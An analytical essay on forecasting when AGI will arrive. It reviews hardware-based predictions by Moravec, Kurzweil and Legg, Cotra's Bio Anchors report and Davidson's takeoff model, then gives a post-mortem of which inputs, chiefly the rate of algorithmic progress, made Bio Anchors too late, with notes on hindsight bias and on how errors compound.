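Predicting when hardware will be powerful enough is different from predicting when a machine will think like a person. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual capabilities by 2040. Moravec (1998) explains in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* that he had put humanlike performance forty years away in *Mind Children*, and that ten years later, in the new book, he still put it forty years away, though on a computer that cost a tenth as much.

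Moravec's own account puts his 1988 forecast at about 2028. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that he predicted AGI for 2010 in his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, and moved the date to 2040 in 1999. Moravec's account seems more reliable, because the book gives 2010 as the date by which a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations a second. A forecast of 2028 is still open, whereas one of 2010 would have clearly failed.

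Moravec based his forecast on cheap machines because he didn't expect anyone to use expensive ones. By 1998 the largest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of his requirement, and he expected their successors to exceed it within a decade. But he doubted that anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to produce one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. Past experience supported him, since AI researchers had moved to ever cheaper computers. From 1960 to 1990 general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold, while a typical AI program still ran on a machine that did about a million instructions a second. In an exchange about the paper published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson challenged Moravec by asking why, if progress depended on the power of the median researcher's computer, the field didn't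 fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers.

### Kurzweil and Legg

Kurzweil's version appears in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, puts the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations a second if a computer only has to reproduce what each region does. To simulate every connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 10² signals a second × 10³ calculations per signal = 10¹⁹

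He used the lower figure.

He also gave a reason for the growth rate. Computing power V is proportional to W, the knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. Substituting one equation into the other makes W grow exponentially. Kurzweil added that the money spent on computing also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate rise. He considered the law behind von Foerster's doomsday date but set it aside because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a finite world. He calculated from the accelerating curve that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second around 2023.

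That date was for hardware, and Kurzweil has repeatedly given 2029 for AI that can do everything a human can, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). In Edge's interview *The Singularity*, he conceded that the software was more controversial than the hardware, and said it would come largely from understanding how the brain works.

Kurzweil's better-known date, 2045, is for the "Singularity", when he expects people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the arithmetic. In the early 2030s, the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, and each $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second. Each year's purchases would then add 10²⁶ calculations a second, which equals his estimate of the combined capacity of all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶, and a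 year's purchases would add a billion times the capacity of humanity. The calculation includes no reason to think that this capacity would be intelligent.

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009), who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, relied less on a hardware threshold. He extended the trend in the fastest supercomputers to 10¹⁸ FLOP a second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back any longer, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He expected useful hints from neuroscience, where experts told him they already had a good idea of how the brain learns from reward. He also guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models able to fill the role of the cortex.

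Legg's most likely year for roughly human-level AGI was 2025, his mean was 2028, and he put 90% of his probability between 2018 and 2036. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the post, objected that such a narrow range required explaining why other well-informed people disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI had similar estimates, but admitted that his selection of people was probably biased. The year 2025 ended without agreement that AGI had arrived, though his range runs until 2036.

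### From running a brain to training one

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the cost of a computer that could run a humanlike mind, but a modern AI system has to be trained first. Developers adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over an enormous number of examples. This takes far more computation than running the finished system for any ordinary length of time. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 account of Cotra's report, gives the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Medium-sized computers can run GPT-3, but training it on them would have taken tens or hundreds of years.

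When Cotra wrote, the hardware to run a brain-sized system already existed. She estimated that a human-level AI would need 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, and a Japanese supercomputer could do 10¹⁷. She therefore asked when someone could afford to train such a system. She was forecasting "transformative AI", with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

She began with a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, who estimated the brain's computing power at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. The middle of that range corresponds to 10¹⁵ synapses (the connections between neurons) each passing on about one signal a second, with each signal counted as about one FLOP. Cotra multiplied 10¹⁵ by ten because she judged that AI designs would use computation less efficiently than brains do.

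Cotra then converted this running speed into the total computation needed for training. At about 10 FLOP per parameter, a system that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP a second has 10¹⁵ parameters, ten thousand times as many as GPT-3. Researchers had measured how training computation grows with the number of parameters, and extending that relationship gave 10³⁰ FLOP or more. The figure depends on the horizon, which is how long the system must act before it finds out whether it did well. This takes a second for someone playing a slot machine but may take ten years for someone founding a company. Cotra used short, medium and long horizons, from minutes to years, and each step up multiplied the requirement by a thousand.

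She added three anchors from biology that avoid this chain of assumptions:

| Anchor | Basis | Training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for the 10⁹ seconds of growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10¹⁵ parameters | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10¹⁵ parameters | 10³³ | 30% |
| Genome | 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, with a long horizon | 10³³ | 10% |
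| Neural network, long horizon | 10¹⁵ parameters | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10²⁰ animals at 10⁵ FLOP a second for 10¹⁶ seconds | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The anchors span 17 orders of magnitude. Cotra weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it, and the weights Alexander lists add up to 90%. Two anchors, with 40% of the weight between them, fall at 10³³ FLOP.

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so 10³³ would have cost $10¹⁶, or ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra forecast three trends that would make this affordable, starting with algorithmic progress. A study of image-recognition systems had found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, because progress is easier on a well-understood task like image recognition. She also expected the price of computation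 to halve every 2.5 years, rather than the recent three or four, because new chips looked promising. Finally, she expected spending on the largest training run to rise from the low millions of dollars to $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years up to a limit of about 1% of national GDP.

If better algorithms and cheaper computing each halve the cost every 2.5 years, a run that cost $10¹⁶ in 2020 costs about $6 × 10¹⁴ in 2025, which is 600,000 times the expected budget of $1 billion. That gap is a little over 19 doublings. The two cost trends and the growth in spending together close 1.3 doublings a year, so by the arrival formula the budget covers the cost after about 15 years, in 2040. Cotra's full calculation, which spread each anchor over a wide range and combined all six, gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

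Alexander tried his own inputs in her spreadsheet. He gave more weight to the lifetime and evolution anchors, dropped the long horizon, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP, lowered economic growth and adjusted the rates of technical progress. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. That is a small change for so many edits, though some pushed the date earlier and others later.

### What Davidson added

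In Bio Anchors, the growth rates don't depend on how capable AI becomes, whereas Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff Speeds*, models AI as speeding up AI research. He defines AGI as AI that could readily perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, where "readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt their work to it within a year.

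The model tracks effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson derives progress in algorithms and chips from the amount of research, rather than fixing growth rates in advance. He assumes that each improvement is harder to find than the last. In his model, as effective compute rises, AI takes over a larger share of tasks, including research tasks, so the amount of research grows. Economic output also rises, which makes more money available for training.

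His main question was how long AI would take to get from automating 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to automating all of them. His best guess was that this needs 10,000 times as much effective compute, or four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight plausible. He built up the answer in stages:

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Four orders of magnitude at half an order a year | 8 |
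| Human investment modelled in more detail, with bottlenecks | 12 |
| The same, with AI automating research and other work | 5 |
| Median of simulations with varied inputs | 3 |

The feedback from AI to research cut the wait from 12 years to five. The last reduction came from varying the inputs together. For example, a low requirement for AGI rules out a large gap below it, so the typical gap in the simulations was smaller than the best guess. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that the organisation that built the software used 10,000 sets of inputs.

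With the same distribution of training requirements as Bio Anchors, the model's median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 that Davidson gives for Cotra's method. He attributes the difference to the speed-up from AI, a higher limit on spending, and the possibility that developers could use enormous amounts of computation to run AI systems after training. The calculation leaves out shortages of training data and delays between developing a system and deploying it. It also assumes that the ideas of 2020 would have been enough to train AGI, given enough computation. If AGI needs a newer idea, more computation may not bring it closer.

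### The spread of recent forecasts

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published in December 2025, collects several later forecasts and adds its own. The AI Futures Project extends METR's time-horizon trend to estimate the effective compute at which AI could do all of a company's coding, and no longer bases the compute requirement on the brain. Two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, then adjusted the results using their judgement.

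| Forecast | Target | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Full automation of coding at an AI company | 2030 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Full automation of coding at an AI company | Mid-2032 |
| Metaculus and Manifold forecasts combined, late 2025 | AGI | 2030 |
| Davidson's model with newer data | AGI | Late 2020s or early 2030s |
| GATE, a related model from Epoch AI | AGI | 2034 |
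| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 |
| The same researchers | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The most optimistic forecasts, from within Anthropic and OpenAI, were 2027 and 2028. The dates around 2030 are not independent, since several rely on the same trends in computation and benchmark scores. They also leave out a lot of uncertainty. Lifland's central 80% range ran from 2027 to 2085, and Kokotajlo, whose median was among the earliest, gave a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

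The AI Futures Project discounts the researchers' median of 2047 because most experts don't seem to have thought deeply about forecasting AGI. The survey's results changed with the wording of its questions, which supports that view. But people who forecast AGI for a living may be unusually inclined to expect it soon, and neither group has yet had an AGI forecast tested.

### A "surprisingly good track record"

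The AI Futures Project thinks forecasting from the brain's computation has "a surprisingly good track record". It singles out Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg for predictions that hold up well against what their contemporaries would probably have said. Some evidence supports this comparison. McCarthy thought the computers of the 1970s were already powerful enough. In 1998 Moravec wrote that many experienced AI researchers scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within decades and found a few centuries more believable. Anyone who now expects AGI in the first half of this century will think Moravec was closer than McCarthy or those researchers.

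But that judgement assumes a date for AGI's arrival. If AGI arrives in 2030, Kurzweil's 2029 will look remarkably accurate and Moravec's 2040 a little late. If it arrives in 2060, all three men will have been decades too early. A forecaster who already expects AGI around 2030 can't cite older forecasts of a similar date as evidence that the method works. Even if the forecasts prove right, they should count as roughly one success, because the three men used much the same argument and history of computing.

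The intermediate predictions allow a fairer test. The early forecasters did well on their broadest claim, that more computation would bring more capable AI. Moravec argued that vision and robotics had stalled because computers were too weak, and that abilities appeared as computing power grew. Developers have since made large gains by scaling up training, which fits his view much better than McCarthy's. But computation is only part of the explanation, because algorithms also improved. In most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, software accounts for more than half of the progress towards AGI.

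These estimates have a mixed record on hardware. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, the leading consumer graphics card in 2023, cost about $1,600 and did about 8 × 10¹³ standard-precision operations a second, so $1,000 bought about 5 × 10¹³. Kurzweil had predicted 10¹⁶ for that year, 200 times as much. Counting the less precise arithmetic that AI systems often use narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Moravec's prediction of 10¹⁴ for $1,000 in the 2020s was close, partly because he thought matching the brain would take a hundredth of the computing power Kurzweil did. Legg's forecast of a supercomputer that could do 10¹⁸ FLOP a second was also close. The first machine to pass that speed on the standard test did so in 2022, two years later than he predicted.

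These estimates did worse at predicting which abilities would come first. Moravec expected person-sized robots to dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage by 2010, and humanlike reasoning to follow three decades later. Computers could write essays and working programs before any robot could be trusted with general housework. Kurzweil expected the software to come largely from studying the brain, but developers built today's language models mainly by training large networks on text. Legg was more accurate in expecting machine learning to supply the missing part.

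Moravec's largest error was about how much people would spend on AI. He expected AI to arrive only once $1,000 machines were powerful enough, because nobody would devote a supercomputer to it. But by 2020 a single training run had cost more than $1 million, and developers later spent far more. Moravec himself wrote in 1998 that a large computer at a factory could train a robot's software once, and the makers could then copy the result into any number of robots. He had asked why anyone would pay for such an expensive machine, and the reason is that it could produce many artificial workers.

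Moravec also suggested that the factory computer might be perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in the robot. He didn't turn this into a training requirement, but 1,000 times 10¹⁴ is 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations over a year. Davidson mentions that developers had completed a training run of that size by 2023, and it did not produce AGI. The requirement implied by Moravec's remark was therefore too low, at least for the algorithms of the time.

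The early dates could still turn out right, for reasons the early forecasters did not give. Suppose $1,000 buys 10¹⁴ operations a second, as Moravec required. A developer with $1 billion can then buy a million times as much and do a training run of about 10²⁷ operations in four months. That is a thousand times the human-lifetime anchor in Bio Anchors and a thousandth of the anchor for a short-horizon neural network. Better algorithms might make up the remaining factor of a thousand. *From AGI to ASI* implies that they raise effective compute by about 2.5 times a year, or roughly ten-thousandfold in a decade. At that rate, a task that needed 10³⁰ FLOP in 2020 would need only 10²⁶ in 2030. AGI around 2030 would then result as much from billion-dollar budgets and better algorithms as from cheap computers matching the brain. Moravec and Kurzweil included neither such budgets nor better algorithms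 when they calculated when a $1,000 machine would match the brain.

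## How do forecasters find out which part of an estimate was wrong?

Forecasters can check part of an estimate before the technology arrives, because they can measure some of its inputs sooner. Once new evidence is in, they can do a post-mortem, which is an analysis of which part of the forecast was wrong. The analyst starts with the original model, including its definition of the target, replaces only one input with its observed value, and records how far the predicted date moves. They then restore the old value and do the same with the next input. Finally, they replace all the inputs together. If the corrected model still gives the wrong answer, either its equations left something out or the target has changed.

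Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass is a good test of the method, because physicists now know the answer. Their formula gave 600 grams, and the modern value is 46 kg. Replacing their fission cross-section of 10 barns with the modern 1.2 raises the result to about 350 kg. Correcting the density of uranium metal from 15 to about 19 grams per cubic centimetre then lowers it to about 220 kg. This is still nearly five times too high, mostly because the formula ignored scattering, a fault in the model's structure that better values for the cross-section or density could not have fixed.

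A post-mortem of an AI forecast can show which inputs have differed from the measured values and how much those differences change the predicted date. It can't confirm that the corrected date is right, because nobody knows yet when AGI will arrive.

### The growth rates in Bio Anchors

Cotra's 2020 report gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI. In his 2026 post-mortem, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander calls this about twenty years too late and blames the growth rate of effective compute. He relies on John Crox, who in 2025 compared the growth rates in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements. The table gives each input's annual growth factor. The last column, which Alexander doesn't calculate, gives each input's share of the shortfall.

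| Input | Cotra | Epoch AI's data | Share of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.4 | 1.7 | 13% |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | 1.4 | 5% |
| Length of training runs | Left out | 1.5 | 27% |
| Algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 | 55% |
| Effective compute | 2.4 | 10.7 | 100% |

Cotra's factors match the trends in her report. For example, if the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, a dollar buys 1.32 times as much each year. But Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected growth of 3.6x a year, and Cotra's three factors multiply to only about 2.4. The 3.6 seems to be a mistake, since it is Epoch AI's figure for physical computation alone (1.7 × 1.4 × 1.5). Crox puts the original growth rate in Davidson's model at about 2.5x.

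The 1.4 for spending is Cotra's rate for the years after 2025. Before then, she expected spending to grow roughly threefold a year. The table therefore compares her long-run rate with a recent measurement. That is reasonable for a forecast of arrival in the 2050s, because most of the forecast period falls after 2025, but it doesn't show that she underestimated spending in the early 2020s.

The shares use logarithms because growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add up:

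share due to algorithms = log(3.0 / 1.3) / log(10.7 / 2.4) ≈ 55%

A simplified calculation, which is not in Alexander's post, turns these rates into years. He describes the gap that Bio Anchors had to cross as about twelve orders of magnitude. If each growth rate stays constant, the arrival formula gives:

| Rates | Yearly growth | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| All of Cotra's | 2.4x | 32 |
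| Only algorithms corrected | 5.5x | 16 |
| Only physical computation corrected | 4.6x | 18 |
| Everything corrected | 10.7x | 12 |

Counting from 2020, the calculation gives an arrival date of 2052 with Cotra's rates and 2032 with Epoch AI's. The 2052 date matches Cotra's median exactly, but this is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out the faster spending growth she assumes before 2025, her ceiling on spending and the wide spread of her anchors.

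Alexander concludes that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project". The algorithms rate was the largest single error, and correcting it alone halves the wait, but correcting physical computation alone shortens it nearly as much. The years saved by each correction also depend on the order in which the corrections are made. Correcting algorithms saves 16 years if it comes first but only six if it comes last, because faster growth in computation has already shortened the wait. A little under half of the shortfall came from outside algorithms when measured by the logarithmic shares, which don't depend on the order.

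Most of that remainder comes from the length of training runs, which Cotra left out. This omission accounts for more of the shortfall than her errors on spending and hardware prices combined. An analyst who checked only the inputs in her spreadsheet would have missed it.

A growth rate that was correct for the past can also be wrong for the future. If the length of a three-month training run grew by 1.5x a year, a run would last about 14 years after a decade, and no company would wait that long. Without growth in run length, the corrected rates give 14 years instead of 12. Spending can't grow at 1.7x a year indefinitely either, so 2032 is an optimistic reading of Epoch AI's figures.

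### Why the rate for algorithms was too low

Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown (2020), which measured how much computation newer systems needed to match AlexNet, a leading system from 2012. They found that this amount halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year. Cotra lowered the gain to about 1.3x, partly because a transformative system might need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

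In the simplified calculation, using 1.7x instead of 1.3x cuts the wait from 32 years to 25, and using 3.0x cuts it to 16. So a little under half of the error from algorithms came from Cotra's adjustment, and the rest was already in the measurement she started with.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why that measurement could be low. Hernandez and Brown's method depends on the performance target researchers choose. An old system can reach an easy target with a modest amount of extra computation, so better algorithms seem to have contributed little. It might need an enormous amount to reach a hard target, which makes algorithms seem to explain nearly all the improvement. AlexNet's performance was an easy target by 2019, while developers of the most advanced AI are working on much harder ones.

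A later study of image recognition by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found a faster rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5x. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses this rate, with an 80% range of roughly 1.8x to 6x. It then applies a separate multiplier to account for how progress towards transformative AI might differ from progress in image recognition. Cotra's downward adjustment served the same purpose, but she included it in a single rate. With a separate multiplier, a critic can accept the measurement and dispute only the adjustment.

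Alexander quotes a related criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that Bio Anchors used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the price of computation, which made its results look more certain than they should have. Alexander suggests that if Cotra had used ranges for these inputs, a formal sensitivity analysis might have shown that they were crucial. She did discuss which inputs mattered most and let readers change them, but her model still gave less than a 10% chance of AGI by the typical median forecast date as of early 2026.

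Tadepalli (2026) uses a formal analysis in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* to study whether AI could keep accelerating its own development with no additional chips or human researchers. He gives each of six inputs a range, draws 200,000 random combinations and calculates how much of the uncertainty in the result would disappear if he knew one input exactly. Knowing how fast AI becomes more efficient would remove 45% of it, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove only 24%.

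This kind of analysis can identify an important input, but its results depend on the ranges the forecaster chooses, so it would not necessarily have corrected Cotra's forecast. She cited halving times of 13 to 36 months, which correspond to gains of 1.3x to 1.9x a year. With that range, the simplified calculation would have given a wait of 22 to 33 years. She would have learned that algorithms mattered a great deal, but her range would still have excluded the 16-year wait that follows from a rate of 3.0x.

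### The requirement is harder to check

The growth rate is only one part of the arrival formula. Crox's re-run of Davidson's model also changed the requirement, and he reported the effect of each change separately. His target was AI that could automate the whole economy:

| Version of Davidson's model | Date |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 2040 |
| New growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| New requirement only | 2032 |
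| Both changes | Late 2028 |

His headline date of about 2030 is the average of three scenarios, whose dates ranged from 2026 to 2035. The scenarios differed in how quickly progress slowed and how much AI could already automate. The new growth rates moved the date by only about six years and the lower requirement moved it by eight, although Alexander writes that the model gives 2030 when Crox uses Epoch AI's numbers. Growth rates matter less here than in the simplified calculation, partly because Davidson's original model already assumed that growth would accelerate as companies invested more and AI took over research.

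Crox based the new growth rates on measurements, but he had no measurement of the requirement. He assumed that the best systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and combined this with Davidson's estimate of how much more effective compute full automation would take. This lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², nearly four orders of magnitude. Crox called this the more debatable of the two changes and thought the share of tasks could plausibly be anything from 1% to 10%. So more than half of the improvement, if it is one, comes from replacing one judgement with another.

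Cotra had also revised the requirement. In 2022 she moved her median from about 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, because it would soon lead to the rest. She also thought such a system could learn from short tasks, which would reduce the compute needed to train it. She expected growing investment to speed up research, but these two changes to the requirement were separate from the faster algorithmic progress that Alexander later emphasised as the cause.

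Part of her ten-year revision therefore came from using a definition that is easier to meet. An analyst who treats the whole difference between 2050 and 2040 as a forecasting error overlooks that change. To separate the effect of the definition from the effect of the inputs, the analyst would have to run the 2020 model with the new definition and the old inputs, then with the old definition and the new inputs.

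Cotra also found an error in the present level, C. She concluded that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed. In the simplified calculation, a tenfold error in C changes the date by less than three years at her growth rate, because it is corrected once, whereas an error in the growth rate adds up every year.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the computation needed for AGI was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander thinks her anchors have held up, because they fit how far AI has come and how far it feels as though it still has to go. Nobody can prove either view until somebody builds AGI. Completed training runs can rule out requirements that were too low, and they have already passed Cotra's human-lifetime anchor of 10²⁴ FLOP without producing AGI. They can't yet show whether a requirement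 of 10³² or 10³⁶ is too high. So growth rates look like the main source of error in a post-mortem partly because analysts can measure them.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Even the corrected rate for algorithms is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that agree fairly closely. Epoch AI found that the computation needed halves about every eight months, an improvement of 2.8x a year. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about 4x in 2025, and a study of the prices of openly available models found about 3x. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several much higher estimates. The highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI.

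| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the computation needed to run a system | 2.5x | 1.5x–7.5x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | The main phase of training | 3x | 1.5x–64x |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly the main phase of training | 3x | 2x–40x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly the main phase of training | 6x | 2x–50x |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | All training | 10x | 2x–50x |
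| MIRI, author's overall view | Catching up with earlier systems | 20x | 2x–200x |

All of these are well above Cotra's 1.3x, so it seems clear that her rate was too low, but much less clear by how much. Algorithms explain about half of the shortfall in Bio Anchors if the true rate is 2.5x, and three quarters if it is 10x.

The MIRI analysis took a score on an index of AI tests and identified the models that had reached it with less training computation than any earlier model. A line through those models shows how quickly the necessary computation fell. Across different scores, the median rate was 16x a year and the weighted average was about 60x. But the full results in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* include a rate of about 30,000x for one score and only 2x for the next one up, which rested on two models released about a month apart.

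Small samples can produce absurd results with this method. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training computation, according to Epoch AI. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives this figure as a warning about calculating progress directly from individual models. A commenter on the MIRI analysis objected that the wide spread between scores made its method unreliable, and suspected that two inefficiently trained models were driving the result. When the author removed both, the weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, so those two models weren't responsible for most of the result. The spread is still a good reason to prefer the median.

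Another problem with the MIRI figure is that it measures how quickly developers reduce the computation needed to reproduce an existing ability. To forecast AGI, the arrival formula requires the rate at which better algorithms help developers go beyond the best existing system, which the MIRI analysis does not estimate. Developers often reproduce an ability with less computation by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier language model, BERT, and took only 3% of the computation to train, but could not have been made this way if BERT had not been trained first.

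The result of the simplified calculation depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If physical computation grows at 3.6x a year, the gap of twelve orders of magnitude closes in 12 years when algorithms improve at 3x a year, in eight years at 10x and in five at 60x. Counting from 2020, the 60x rate gives an arrival date of 2025, but that year ended without agreement that AGI had arrived. If the gap was twelve orders of magnitude, 60x can't have been the right rate for the whole period.

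There may not even be a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer designs at different amounts of computation. Ho and colleagues had estimated a gain of 22,000x in a decade, which averages about 2.7x a year. With small training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over a decade could be as little as 20x, about 1.35x a year, close to Cotra's figure. Most of the difference comes from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because its advantage over older designs grows with computation. The switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, at the amounts of computation developers used in 2023.

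The evidence for this comes from small experiments. The largest used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Epoch AI points out that the researchers extrapolated their results by five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of modern training. They also didn't run experiments on improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain most of the recent progress. But if the researchers are right, Bio Anchors has a structural fault that changing the growth rates one at a time can't correct. Its formula treats computation and algorithms as separate factors, but some of the gain from algorithms would appear only because developers had bought more computation. Part of the 55% that the simplified calculation assigns to algorithms would then be due to spending.

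Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had objected more broadly to the structure of Bio Anchors. He expected new ideas to make its calculation irrelevant, rather than merely speed up a trend. Alexander finds that this had not happened by early 2026. The closest case was in 2024, when models arrived that do much more computation while answering a question. After that, the length of tasks that AI could complete grew faster. He considers this change too small to explain Cotra's error, but training computation has become a less complete measure of what an AI system can do.

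### Hindsight and excuses

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Before President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes, for a study published in 1975. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened.

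A low estimate like Cotra's 1.3x was defensible in 2020, although the same bias can make it look like an obvious blunder. A rate of 3x a year means that the computation needed for a given result halves every seven or eight months, and the halving times she cited were all longer. Besides Hernandez and Brown's result for image recognition, on which she based her estimate, she cited software for a class of mathematical planning problems, where the time to find a solution halved every 13 months, and a review of six fields with halving times of 13 to 36 months. Hobbhahn correctly guessed that progress would be faster, but he had two more years of data. Cotra's use of a single value is harder to defend, because Hernandez and Brown also reported faster progress for some language systems and some systems that learn by trial and error. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress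 than on any of her other main inputs, and that many readers would want to change her figure.

Analysts can guard against hindsight bias by asking separately whether an input was wrong and whether the forecaster should have known it at the time. Answering the second question means reconstructing the evidence then available, preferably from the forecaster's own notes. Cotra's report makes this unusually easy because she recorded her sources, adjustments and doubts.

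Judging a forecast by current opinion is another mistake. Alexander says the Bio Anchors forecast was twenty years too late, but AGI had not arrived when he wrote, so he was comparing Cotra's date with what other forecasters then believed. He also notes that the re-run of Davidson's model "matches the current vibes", which is weak support for it because opinions change quickly. During 2025, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, several prominent forecasters adopted later dates for fully automated coding. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. If an analyst had measured older forecasts against these medians, the error of every one would have changed by more than a year in three months.

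Comparing forecasts is still useful when they differ because of new measurements. Epoch AI's growth rates are evidence against Cotra's inputs regardless of anyone's beliefs about AGI, but they are evidence against her date only to the extent that her estimate of the compute required was right.

Forecasters also defend their own failures. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed the predictions of 284 experts on politics and economics for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When confident predictions failed, the experts often said that the event had almost happened or would still happen later. Some blamed an unforeseeable shock, and others argued that they had made the right mistake, because erring in the other direction would have been more dangerous. Experts whose forecasts had failed found such arguments more convincing than did experts whose forecasts had succeeded.

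Some of these defences can be true, since an estimate can be right except for one input and a technology can arrive late. The claim that Bio Anchors would have worked with a more accurate rate of algorithmic progress resembles the defence that a forecast was almost right. It is more than an excuse because it identifies the input, replaces it with an outside measurement and lets anyone recalculate the date. It would be stronger if analysts chose the new value without looking at the date it produced, then tested the corrected model on later data.

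Forecasters should examine apparent successes in the same way. Effective compute grew much faster in the early 2020s than the long-run rate Cotra assumed. If transformative AI nevertheless arrives in 2052, her median will look exactly right, but either growth will have slowed sharply after the early 2020s or her estimate of the compute required will have been far too low.

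## Do the errors in such an estimate cancel out?

When a forecaster multiplies several rough numbers, some may be too high and others too low, so the errors can partly offset each other. In Frisch and Peierls's calculation, two smaller errors made up for part of a very large one. This is a common defence of rough estimates, but it holds only if the errors don't tend to be in the same direction.

### The square-root rule

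Suppose an estimate multiplies n factors, and the logarithm of each has a typical error (its standard deviation) of σ. If the errors are independent, their variances add up to nσ², so the logarithm of the product has a typical error of √n × σ. With six factors, that is about 2.4 times the error of a single factor, rather than six times.

The errors only partly cancel out. Each extra factor makes the product less certain, but by less than it would if every error pointed the same way.

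Correlation weakens the effect. Let ρ be the correlation between any two of the errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always move together. The variance, the square of the typical error, is then:

variance = nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Suppose each of the six factors is typically off by a factor of 3, so σ is about 0.48 in base-ten logarithms. The last column of the table converts the error in the product into years, for a technology whose key resource grows by half an order of magnitude a year.

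| Correlation between errors | Product typically off by a factor of | Date off by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.3 years |
| 0.5 | 150 | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 729 | 5.7 years |

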